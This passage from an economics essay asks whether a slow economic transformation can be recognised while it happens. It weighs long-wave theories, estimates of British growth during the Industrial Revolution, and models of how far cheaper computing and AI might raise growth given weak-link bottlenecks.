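Pereira points out in *New technologies* that Kondratieff relied mainly on nineteenth-century prices. Prices can rise and fall for monetary reasons, so a wave in prices need not mean a wave in output. Later researchers used spectral analysis to look for a wave in output. This method breaks a series into cycles of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for.

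Studies of long waves have produced conflicting results. Grinin and colleagues, who believe in long waves, acknowledge that most mainstream economists do not. They cite several studies that found no long waves in the output of individual countries, and others that found none in world production. However, *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010) found a cycle of 52 to 53 years in world output between 1870 and 2007. By their estimate, a cycle that strong would appear by chance 4 to 5 percent of the time, which is just within the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

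That is weak evidence for a law of history. The 137 years they studied contain only about two and a half such cycles. One bad period from 1914 to 1945 and one long boom afterwards could produce much of the pattern without any regular cycle. A result that would occur by chance about one time in twenty is also less convincing when many teams have looked and most found nothing.

Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020) find in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* that developing countries now generate the wave in world growth, whereas the richest countries generated it before. If new technologies caused the waves, the countries that adopt those technologies first should show the waves most clearly. Grinin can answer that poorer countries are bound to catch up in the middle phase of the revolution he describes. But the industrialisation of China and other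 large economies would explain a surge in world growth just as well, without any underlying cycle.

### Dating in hindsight

The waves also vary in length more than their usual description suggests. The table compares Perez's starting dates, as listed in You On AI's *Technological Revolutions Framework*, with the long waves that Grinin and his co-authors use.

| Perez's revolution | Start | Long wave | Length of wave |
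|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771 | 1787–1849 | 62 years |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1849–1895 | 46 years |
| Steel and electricity | 1875 | 1895–1947 | 52 years |
| Oil and mass production | 1908 | late 1940s–early 1980s | about 35 years |
| Information technology | 1971 | since the early 1980s | unfinished |

The fourth wave lasted only about 35 years. Grinin and his co-authors explain that the start of the cybernetic revolution shortened its downswing, but they could say so only once they knew when growth had recovered. Perez's revolutions began 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. The last began in 1971, so if the next interval falls within that range, the next revolution should start between 2004 and 2034.

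Her turning point has also moved. AndyHinesight's *next economy is it really different this time* describes her cycle as about fifty years split roughly in half, which would put the middle of the information age in the late 1990s. This fits her 2002 book, which treated the dotcom bubble as the turning point. According to Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, she now includes the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the golden age has yet to come and allows for another crash. Carlota Perez's *videos of lectures and panels* lists a June 2025 talk whose title still places the world "at a turning point", with either a long conflict or a golden age to follow. By then the turning point had lasted about 25 years, as long as an installation period.

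Other long-wave writers read the same years differently. *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory*, for example, forecast that the decade then under way would probably bring worldwide expansion. The scheme is of little use for recognising a transformation while it is happening when specialists cannot agree on whether they are living through an upswing or a turning point.

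### Institutions, sectors and output

Defenders can reply that this criticism mistakes the purpose of the theories. Perez describes her subject in *Beyond the Technological Revolution* as the relationship between technology and economic development, finance and institutions, with a growing emphasis on the role of the state and society. Lebdioui (2025), who interviewed her, says her next book will analyse how government, business and civil society bring about golden ages. A golden age in this sense is something people have to achieve, so its absence shows that they have not done so yet rather than that a forecast of output has failed.

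This is a fair defence of Perez, whose account of bubbles and regulation would be valuable even if no two revolutions took the same time. But it also means her account is not much help in judging whether growth is about to change. The defence works less well for Grinin and his co-authors, because they make claims about output. They say the 1950s and 1960s grew unusually fast because an upswing coincided with the start of a production revolution, and for the same reason they expect the sixth wave to be stronger than the fifth. They also name the sector that should lead. These claims could prove false, which makes their theory more useful for testing where computing and biotechnology are heading, even though its evidence is weaker. However, they also say the end of the cybernetic revolution may make long waves disappear, so a missing seventh wave would not count against them.

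### Expectations for the 2020s and 2030s

| Theory | 2020s | 2030s | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetic revolution | Existing information technology spreads; innovation stays slow | A breakthrough in one branch of medicine, then self-regulating systems in many fields | A transformation led by AI before the mid-2030s, or no medical breakthrough by the late 2040s |
| Perez's revolutions | A prolonged turning point, perhaps with another crash | A golden age of information technology if institutions change; biotechnology may still be in gestation | Broad, stable growth without any reform of institutions |
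| Sixth long wave | The fifth wave ends and the sixth may begin | An upswing led by health or by the NBIC group | No rise in world growth by about 2040 |
| Converging technologies | Large gains in human abilities and productivity from combining the four fields | The same, since "early decades" sets no firm deadline | Close cooperation between the fields with no such gains |

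## How the Industrial Revolution looked while it was happening

Perez and Grinin both use the Industrial Revolution as a model for the present. It is also the best-documented slow transformation, so we can use it to study how much people living through one could have known.

Many people at the time thought Britain was in decline. Adam Smith remarked in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that five years seldom passed without a book or pamphlet claiming to show that the country was losing its people, its manufactures and its trade. Smith disagreed. He explained that progress is often too gradual to notice over a few years, and that people who see particular trades or districts decline suspect that the whole country is declining too. He recommended comparing dates far apart. Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, quotes his conclusion that England certainly produced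 much more than it had in 1660, and had produced much more in 1660 than a century before that.

Smith had few figures to go on. Britain had no national accounts and held its first census only in 1801. Around 1780 the philosopher Richard Price still argued that the population had fallen since 1688, although it was growing faster than earlier in the century. Economic historians have had to reconstruct British growth from scattered records, and their estimates have changed a great deal.

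### A slower revolution

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's detailed 1962 estimates showed growth jumping around 1800, which fitted the popular idea of a "take-off" into modern growth. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley each lowered the figures, and in 1992 they published a joint revision. *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2003) compares the estimates. Charles Feinstein calculated the older productivity figures from Deane and Cole's output figures.

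| Percent a year | Output, older figures | Output, Crafts and Harley | Total factor productivity, older figures | Total factor productivity, Crafts and Harley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1801–1831 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| 1831–1860 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two sets of figures barely differ before 1800 or after 1831. Between those dates, Crafts and Harley cut estimated output growth by almost a third and productivity growth by nearly three-quarters. Productivity growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, and it fell by more because the estimates of those contributions had not come down with output. In the revised figures, growth climbs steadily instead of jumping. Much of it came from a larger workforce. Output per worker grew by only about 0.2 percent a year in the first period, 0.5 percent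 in the second and 1.1 percent in the third.

Newer data show much the same pattern. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) found that output per worker rose only 15.9 percent between 1770 and 1820. US income per person, growing at its usual 2 percent a year, rises that much in less than eight years. In a later review of the research, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) concluded that growth had accelerated gradually, without a take-off.

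### Why cotton barely moved the total

A sector's contribution to growth is its share of output multiplied by its own growth rate. A sector with 5 percent of output that grows 8 percent a year therefore adds 0.4 percentage points. If the rest of the economy grows at 1 percent, the total grows at 1.35 percent. That is 0.35 points faster than if every sector had grown at 1 percent, a difference small enough that one bad harvest could hide it.

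British cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, or roughly 7 percent a year. Iron output rose four and a half times, but most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent over those 45 years. Even in the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam together made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing.

Earlier estimates had given these industries too much weight. Walther Hoffmann, who compiled an index of British industrial output in 1955, lacked data for many trades and assumed that they had grown at the average rate of the others. This doubled the effective weights of cotton and iron, from 6 percent of industry each to 12 percent. Suppose that cotton grew 7 percent a year, iron 3.4 percent and everything else 1 percent. Industry as a whole would then have grown 1.5 percent a year with the lower weights and 2 percent with the higher ones.

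Deane and Cole's figures were also too high because they relied too heavily on overseas trade and, as Crafts found, because they had corrected incomes for inflation with an unsuitable price index. In *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), Harley concluded that industrial growth had been about a third slower than existing estimates. This implied that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century had been nearly twice as high as historians had assumed, and that Britain was already fairly industrial before the famous inventions.

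A fast sector does not stay small if it keeps up its pace. With the same growth rates of 8 and 1 percent, and with prices held constant, the total changes as follows:

| Years from the start | Fast sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent | 1.35 percent |
| 20 | 17 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 40 | 43 percent | 4.0 percent |

British growth never settled near 4 percent. Cotton's growth eventually slowed, and because its price fell, its share of income rose less than its volume. The arithmetic explains why a revolution in a few trades is hardly visible in national growth at first, but it does not follow that it will become visible later.

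### What the averages hide

In "Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution" (1992), the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that these calculations hid a real upheaval. They distrusted the data, which left out glass, pottery, chemicals and other trades that were changing quickly. Crafts had also assumed that services grew no faster than industry, although transport and finance were changing too. Errors of this sort would all make growth look slower, so they would not cancel out.

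Their other objection would hold even if the data were perfect. Berg and Hudson thought the revolution consisted of changes such as rapid population growth, new uses of women's and children's labour, and whole regions specialising in one trade. They also pointed out that Crafts had looked for a prolonged rise in the trend growth of industrial production in seven European countries and found one only in Britain and Hungary. Yet Germany and Russia plainly industrialised. Either the figures are far from accurate, or a country can industrialise without any lasting rise in the growth rate of its industry. Either possibility makes it harder to recognise a transformation from growth figures.

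Crafts and Harley agreed that Britain's growth between 1750 and 1850 was unique for its time, and they stressed the movement of workers out of farming. The share of the population that depended on industry rose from about 34 percent in 1759 to 46 percent in 1851. The dispute is more about how widely productivity improved outside cotton and iron.

In *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, Peter Temin tested whether productivity had risen in many industries or only a few, without using output data. He applied David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which a country exports whatever it makes relatively cheaply. If only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have exported those and imported its other manufactures. But it also exported large amounts of pottery, silverware, soap and stationery, so Temin inferred that productivity had risen across many trades.

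Harley and Crafts replied with a computer model of the whole economy. In the model, extra farm workers add less and less food, so a growing population has to import some of it. The country pays for those imports by exporting more goods of all kinds, including goods that have not become any cheaper to make. The model shows that Britain's varied exports are compatible with narrow progress, but it does not show that progress was narrow. Voth noted in *The Longest Years* that the reply might require Crafts and Harley to modify their earlier emphasis on agriculture's contribution to growth.

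Antràs and Voth provide the best independent check, by measuring productivity from prices. If an economy gets more out of the same inputs, someone must receive the extra income, as higher wages, rents or returns on capital. Total factor productivity growth therefore equals the growth of these payments, each weighted by its share of national income. Antràs and Voth used sources largely separate from those behind the output figures, and also found slow growth. But both methods assume competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so if Berg and Hudson are right to doubt those assumptions, both results are wrong in the same way.

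The low estimates from the 1980s have also risen a little since then. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts took account of evidence that more people worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than previously thought. Fewer workers must therefore have moved into industry afterwards, so more of the rise in industrial output came from each worker producing more. His revised figure for industrial labour productivity growth lies between the 1980s estimates and the older, higher ones.

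Even the date of the industrial acceleration is uncertain. R. V. Jackson reworked the data and found that the acceleration could have begun in the 1780s instead of the 1810s, and Crafts and Harley accepted that this was possible. If specialists with two centuries of hindsight can't settle the date to within thirty years, nobody could have done so at the time.

### Growth before the factories

If growth was slow during the Industrial Revolution and Britain was already fairly rich at the start, some growth must have come earlier. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson traced English productivity from 1250 to 1870 to find out when (*When Did Growth Begin?*, 2025).

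The main evidence is wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for the period. When land is fixed, more workers means less land for each, so wages fall. When plague cut the English population by half between 1300 and 1450, wages rose, and they fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, population and wages began to rise together.

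In its simplest form the method is one equation:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

Here α measures how strongly extra people push wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death of 1348, which killed a great many people for reasons unrelated to wages. Using the changes between 1340 and 1360, they put α at 0.70, so 10 percent more workers lowered wages by about 7 percent. If the population grew by 10 percent and wages did not fall, productivity must have risen by about 7 percent.

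They found no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. They estimated the 1600 date but fixed the 1810 date in advance. The simple model gives a 60 percent chance that growth started before the Civil War of the 1640s and a 73 percent chance that it started before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The political settlement of 1688 is therefore unlikely to have started English growth, though it may have helped to sustain it. Printing and Atlantic trade fit the timing better.

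The size of the later step depends on what counts as productivity. The simple model gives productivity growth of 19 percent per decade after 1810, and adding capital reduces this to 16 percent. Allowing land to matter less as coal replaced firewood and fodder accounts for most of the further fall to 5 percent. In the full model, a 1 percent increase in land would have raised output by 0.54 percent before 1760 but by only 0.29 percent in 1860. Escaping the limits of land was perhaps the most important development of the period, but the model treats it as a change in the structure of the economy rather than as productivity growth.

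Other estimates differ. A 2023 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues put growth at 3 percent per decade from 1600 and 6 percent per decade from 1770. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) analysed output per person instead and found no trend growth until the 1660s, then one acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and another after it. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) put growth in output per person at 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870. These results are compatible with a single change of phase in how economies grow only if it took at least two centuries.

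Growth this slow would have been very hard to notice. In the simple model, productivity after 1600 rose by 4 percent in an average decade, but temporary swings were typically just as large. By a rough calculation, productivity would have fallen in about one decade in four.

### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected

The three most famous economists of the period all expected growth to end. Smith thought that a country's soil, climate and position limited how much wealth it could acquire, and that wages and profits would both be low once it reached that limit. He doubted any country had reached it yet. He also repeated the common belief that Britain's population would take at least 500 years to double. At the growth rate Crafts gives for 1770 to 1820, 1.13 percent a year, it would double in about 62 years.

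Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that any rise in wages makes the population grow until wages fall again, and Kremer later argued the same about most of history. Malthus had good reason to think so, because for centuries English wages had fallen when the population grew and risen when it shrank, and they had fallen slightly since 1730. But his theory was already failing. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English population could grow by only about 0.5 percent a year without wages falling. By 1820, it was 35 percent larger than that limit would have allowed. Crafts calculates that in earlier times the excess would have cut wages by about 25 percent, but wages in 1820 were 11.6 percent higher than in 1770.

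The clearest sign of the transformation was that wages had not collapsed. To see it, Malthus would have needed population and wage series going back centuries, which historians assembled only in the twentieth century. He also could not have tested his theory by watching events, because populations recovered too slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that after a plague the population took between 116 and 354 years to recover half of its loss, depending on how they treat changes in days worked.

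In 1817, Ricardo expected a growing population to force farmers onto worse land. Food would cost more, landlords would collect higher rents, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. He allowed that better machinery and farming methods would delay that point, and he thought it was far off. Profits instead rose from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, according to Crafts, while landowners' share fell.

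All three had considered machines. Smith described an early steam engine in his first chapter, and in 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on whether machinery harmed workers. They treated inventions as postponing the limit set by land, as every earlier invention they knew about had done.

### Signs that people could have seen

Growth figures did not exist, but some narrower signs did.

The number of English patents grew by about 0.5 percent a year until 1757 and by 3.6 percent a year afterwards. By the 1780s, anyone with access to the records could have seen the change clearly by counting patents. But a count gives a useless invention as much weight as Watt's steam engine.

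**Coal.** The energy that England and Wales got from coal changed as follows, in figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce:

| Year | Energy from coal (petajoules) | Share of all energy | Growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 11 percent | |
| 1700 | 84 | 50 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 1750 | 141 | 61 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 1800 | 409 | 79 percent | 2.2 percent |
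| 1850 | 1,689 | 92 percent | 2.9 percent |

Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, before anyone had built a working steam engine of the kind that later drove factories. Its use then grew more slowly for fifty years, so an observer in 1750 might have concluded that the change was nearly over.

Visitors noticed how fast Manchester grew, from about 20,000 people in the 1750s to more than 300,000 in 1851. But rapid growth was not a sure sign of industrialisation. London had grown from 55,000 people to 475,000 between 1520 and 1670, mostly through trade, and no factories followed for another century.

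The falling price of cotton yarn was probably the sharpest signal available. A pound of fine yarn cost 38 shillings in 1786 and less than 7 shillings in 1807, although most other prices rose in those years. But Adam Smith had already reported a larger fall over a longer period. He estimated that a watch movement that cost twenty pounds in the mid-seventeenth century was worse than one that cost about twenty shillings in 1776. He added that the price of clothing had not fallen comparably, although seven years earlier Richard Arkwright had patented the machine that would soon transform cotton spinning.

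To spot a new mode of growth, Hanson advised looking for a small part of the economy that is growing unusually fast. In 1790 that would have led to cotton, but a century earlier it could have led to watches. Cotton mattered more because almost everyone buys cloth and it could also be sold abroad, so demand could grow enormously as the price fell. When a product's price fell fast, it was therefore worth asking how much people would buy if it became very cheap, which a record of its prices cannot show.

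### One success among many attempts

By Mokyr's figures, growth eventually rose from between 0.15 and 0.20 percent a year, with frequent setbacks, to a much steadier 1.5 percent or more. Output per worker showed little sign of this large change for the first fifty years. A transformation was under way in 1800 despite low growth, so low growth alone does not rule one out now.

The same slow growth followed inventions that led to no such change. Mokyr lists the mechanical clock, movable type, gunpowder, spectacles and iron-casting among medieval Europe's achievements, and finds it hard to argue that they did much for output. He thinks the main reason was that people did not understand why their techniques worked. They made iron without metallurgy and mined without geology, so each advance did little to help them find the next.

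Whole economies have also flourished and then stalled, including ancient Rome, Song China and seventeenth-century Holland. The model that Bouscasse and colleagues use can produce such golden ages. In it, productivity growth of 3 percent per decade is enough to double wages in the long run, and if that growth stops, wages sink back over several centuries. Even someone in 1750 who knew that England had been growing slowly for 150 years could reasonably have expected it to stall, as Holland, the nearest comparison, had done.

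Britain is a single success, so its experience can't tell us how often a promising technology leads to a transformation.

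## Why far cheaper computing has moved growth so little

Cotton could matter so much to Britain because people bought far more cloth as it became cheaper. Economists ask whether firms and households will buy so much more computing as its price falls that it becomes a growing share of the economy. Growth models give opposite forecasts depending on the answer. Similarly, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve.

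### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch to something when its price falls relative to the alternatives. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to a firm's other inputs. At an elasticity of 1, the firm uses twice as much computing relative to those inputs, and computing's share of its spending stays the same. At 0.5 it uses only about 1.4 times as much, and the share falls. At 1.25 it uses nearly 2.4 times as much, and the share rises.

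Nordhaus built a growth model on this idea. He started from the observation that people cannot eat the output of their phones, and that production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. His model has two inputs: labour, which stands for everything that improves slowly, and information capital, which improves quickly. In any year,

growth of output = *a* × growth of effective information capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour

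Here *a* is information capital's share of income, and "effective" means that a machine twice as good counts as two. Long-run growth depends on what happens to *a*.

| Elasticity | Spending on computing, relative to other inputs, when its relative price halves | Long-run share of information capital | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (or any value below 1) | falls 29 percent | approaches zero | output per person stops growing |
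| 1 | stays the same | constant | steady |
| 1.25 (or any value above 1) | rises 19 percent | approaches one | accelerates without limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, improvements in computers eventually stop adding to growth, even if they continue for ever. In Nordhaus's model, output per person stops growing altogether only because he assumed that nothing else improves.

If the elasticity is above 1, almost all income eventually goes to information capital, and output becomes proportional to it. Computers then produce the output that pays for more and better computers, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. Nordhaus found this surprising enough to check with a simulation. He held the labour force constant, let capital improve by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. After about 70 years, growth was too fast to fit on his chart. Wages were growing by 200 percent a year in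 year 80, although workers received a vanishing share of income. If capital improves more slowly, growth takes much longer to reach such rates.

So even under assumptions that guarantee a growth explosion, cheap computing can take most of a lifetime to produce one. Those assumptions may not hold, since Nordhaus could not tell from past studies whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the US was above or below 1.

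### Baumol's cost disease

Nordhaus's model concerns how firms produce things, but a similar argument applies to what people buy. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that industries with slow productivity growth become more expensive relative to others. If people keep buying their products, those industries take a growing share of spending and slow the growth of the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

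Nordhaus gives the example of an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Productivity grows by 10 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, and people initially spend half their money on each, so total consumption grows by about 5 percent a year. If demand is inelastic, spending shifts towards handicrafts. Once handicrafts take 90 percent of spending, consumption grows by only 1 percent a year, although productivity growth has not slowed in either sector. If demand is elastic, spending shifts towards information instead and consumption growth rises towards 10 percent, which Nordhaus calls "cost euphoria".

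Cost euphoria, in which spending shifts toward the industry with faster productivity growth, cannot produce explosive growth. Total growth is an average of growth in the two industries, so it can never exceed the faster industry's rate. Only substitution in production has no such ceiling, because information capital then helps to make more of itself. In US consumption data, Nordhaus found mild cost disease, in which spending shifts toward the slower industry, rather than cost euphoria.

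### Weak links

Treating all labour as one input hides the fact that computers replace people in some tasks long before others. Michael Kremer, who also proposed the population theory of accelerating growth, published a model in 1993 that deals with this. As Conversable Economist recounts, he named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to explode in 1986. This would have happened even if every other part had been perfect. A weak link in this sense is any task that is essential to production and improves slowly.

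Jones points out that there are more radiologists now, with higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job. When a computer does three-quarters of a radiologist's work, the radiologist can become more valuable, because the remaining quarter now limits how many patients a hospital can treat.

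Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned this idea into a model of the US economy. They make four main assumptions:

- Production requires a fixed list of tasks, and doing more of one barely makes up for doing less of another. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.
- Either people or machines can do a given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.
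- Machines tend to take over the tasks on which firms spend most on labour.
- Inventions provide new ways to do old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over, they then asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

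In the model, handing a task to a machine does not immediately raise total factor productivity, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at a task where the worker would have improved little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They doubt that a graduate today, working without a computer, would write much better essays than one in 1950.

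If machines had improved as fast as they did, but only at the tasks they already did in 1950, US total factor productivity would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023. Improving machines at the same tasks soon stops helping much, because the other tasks limit production. Growth continued because machines took over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, at a fairly steady rate. This helps explain why growth was so ordinary while computers improved so much.

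The 87 percent figure is fragile, however. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result largely disappears. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk on the paper that February, gives an advantage of 5 points and attributes around half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change.

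Official income statistics, which do not depend on ChatGPT, provide better evidence for weak links. Computers accounted for about 3.7 percent of US business income before the dotcom boom and 4.3 percent at its height, but their share has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Firms now use far more computing than in 2000 and pay a smaller share of their income for it, which is consistent with an elasticity below 1. The rise in the late 1990s suggests that the elasticity may not always be below 1.

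### What infinite software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti's model puts a figure on the gain from free software. With software at about 2 percent of US output, total output would multiply by

(1 − 0.02)^(σ / (σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula is easiest to understand when σ is 0.5, because the exponent is then −1. It works like a job that takes 100 minutes, 2 of which go on software. If that step becomes instant, the job takes 98 minutes, and output per hour rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. No further improvement in software can save any more time.

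The same formula applies to larger parts of the economy. Jones and Tonetti guess that work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for half of all labour income, or a third of output.

| σ | Software (2 percent of output) | Work done on computers (a third) | Half of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 5.1 | 16 |
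| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

*Number of times output multiplies if the tasks become unlimited and nothing else changes*

Free software adds little on any row except the last, but the gain from larger parts of the economy depends almost entirely on σ. Unlimited brainpower gives a one-time increase of about a fifth in the size of the economy if σ is 0.3, and makes the economy five times as large if σ is 0.8. Nobody can observe σ directly. Jones and Tonetti argue that it must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, which averages 0.3 in one survey of past studies and ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 in two recent studies. If Nordhaus is right that this elasticity may be close to 1, σ could be much higher than Jones and Tonetti assume.

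The 19 percent gain at σ = 0.3 also depends on the condition that nothing else changes, which means that everyone whose work the computers take over sits idle. By a rough calculation, the gain would be nearly 80 percent if these people and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well. An accountant cannot rewire a house without training, so the true figure should lie somewhere in between and rise as people retrain.

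### Growth to 2040 and beyond

The calculations so far give one-off gains, or level effects. To study growth, Jones and Tonetti add a loop they call a flywheel, in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines automate more tasks, including some in research. The flywheel raises growth, while the weak links limit it.

They simulate two futures. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace. Growth rises slowly, from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. For 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines will eventually do everything or people will always have to do 3 percent of tasks. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything and fades if they can't.

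In the second future, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year. In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May raise the 2040 figure to 13 percent, a rate that would double income in less than six years. According to Bayesian Investor's critical essay *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the version with faster growth assumes an elasticity of only 0.2.

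In the May slides, the second future starts with growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the actual rate, so the economy is not on that path now. It is still a useful extreme case, because the explosion takes decades even when every machine improves as computers do. Jones and Tonetti expect the actual path to fall between the two futures, so growth in 2040 could be almost any rate from 2 to 13 percent.

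### The bottleneck in research

Computing became cheaper only because a growing number of people worked on it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher in chips therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level, although overall progress looked steady from outside. Drug research has also become less productive.

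Jones and Tonetti take their assumptions about research from this work. In their model, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Automation can supply some of that research, but research has weak links too. Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates. Whether AI research could sustain itself without people is a separate question that depends on how quickly its own problems get harder.

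### Writing code and releasing software

Programming is the best place to look for weak links today, because AI tools spread there early and each stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

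| Stage of the work | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes ready for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the gap to the work people still do between a commit and a release, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. The pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, close to the values Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

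They also studied the use of new apps in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. More of the new apps had almost no users. Either the additional apps are poor, or people take time to discover good ones, and the data cannot show which.

This is good evidence that gains shrink on the way to the final product, but the elasticity is less certain. A release can contain one small correction or a year's work. If AI leads developers to put more into each release, output has risen by more than 30 percent. If much of the new code is padding, much of the 17-fold increase was not a real gain. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. It does show that bottlenecks ease as tools improve, since autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent and the agents added most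 of the rest.

An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), found much smaller effects even at the coding stage. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written functions, the small building blocks of code, in the work of 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the US but had raised code contributions by only 3.6 percent, so much of the AI's code must have replaced code that people would have written anyway. The study covered programmers in general and mostly older tools, whereas Demirer and his co-authors measured the effect on people who chose to adopt new ones.

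### Whether machines could take over many links at once

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over tasks gradually, as they have since 1950. Critics reply that past machines each did one thing, whereas AI systems can apply what they learn in one task to others. Bayesian Investor argues that AI gained this ability about ten years ago, too recently to affect data that end between 2017 and 2023. He expects robots to match a typical person at general work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He says almost all of his disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about when those robots will arrive.

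His timing assumes that recent progress on mental tasks will carry over to physical ones, and he offers little evidence beyond some promising work on robot hands. Self-driving cars are a reason for caution. Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since the 2005 DARPA race, a driverless-vehicle contest run by a US defence research agency.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) formalises the idea that tasks get automated together. In its model, doing a task generates data that can train machines for similar tasks. Automation can therefore spread even between tasks that have nothing directly in common, as long as a chain of similar tasks connects them. But if a few data-rich industries are only weakly connected to the rest of the economy, they automate quickly while other industries lag behind.

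The last tasks are also slow to automate in this model. Unless investment keeps adding to the stock of machines, the share of work that people do falls according to a power law, so if it halves between year 10 and year 20, it may not halve again until year 40. With continued investment, growth eventually explodes, but wages stagnate in the long run instead of soaring as they do in Nordhaus's simulation. The model therefore supports the critics' view that automation can spread suddenly at first, but also Jones and Tonetti's view that the last tasks are hard to automate.

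Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that inventors will not spread their efforts evenly, although Jones and Tonetti's model assumes they will. Scarcity is greatest at weak links, so anyone who removes one can expect to be well paid. The criticism is sound, but the incentive is not new. Baumol described the rising relative cost of slow-improving services sixty years ago, and many of those services still improve slowly.

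### New methods that avoid the weak link

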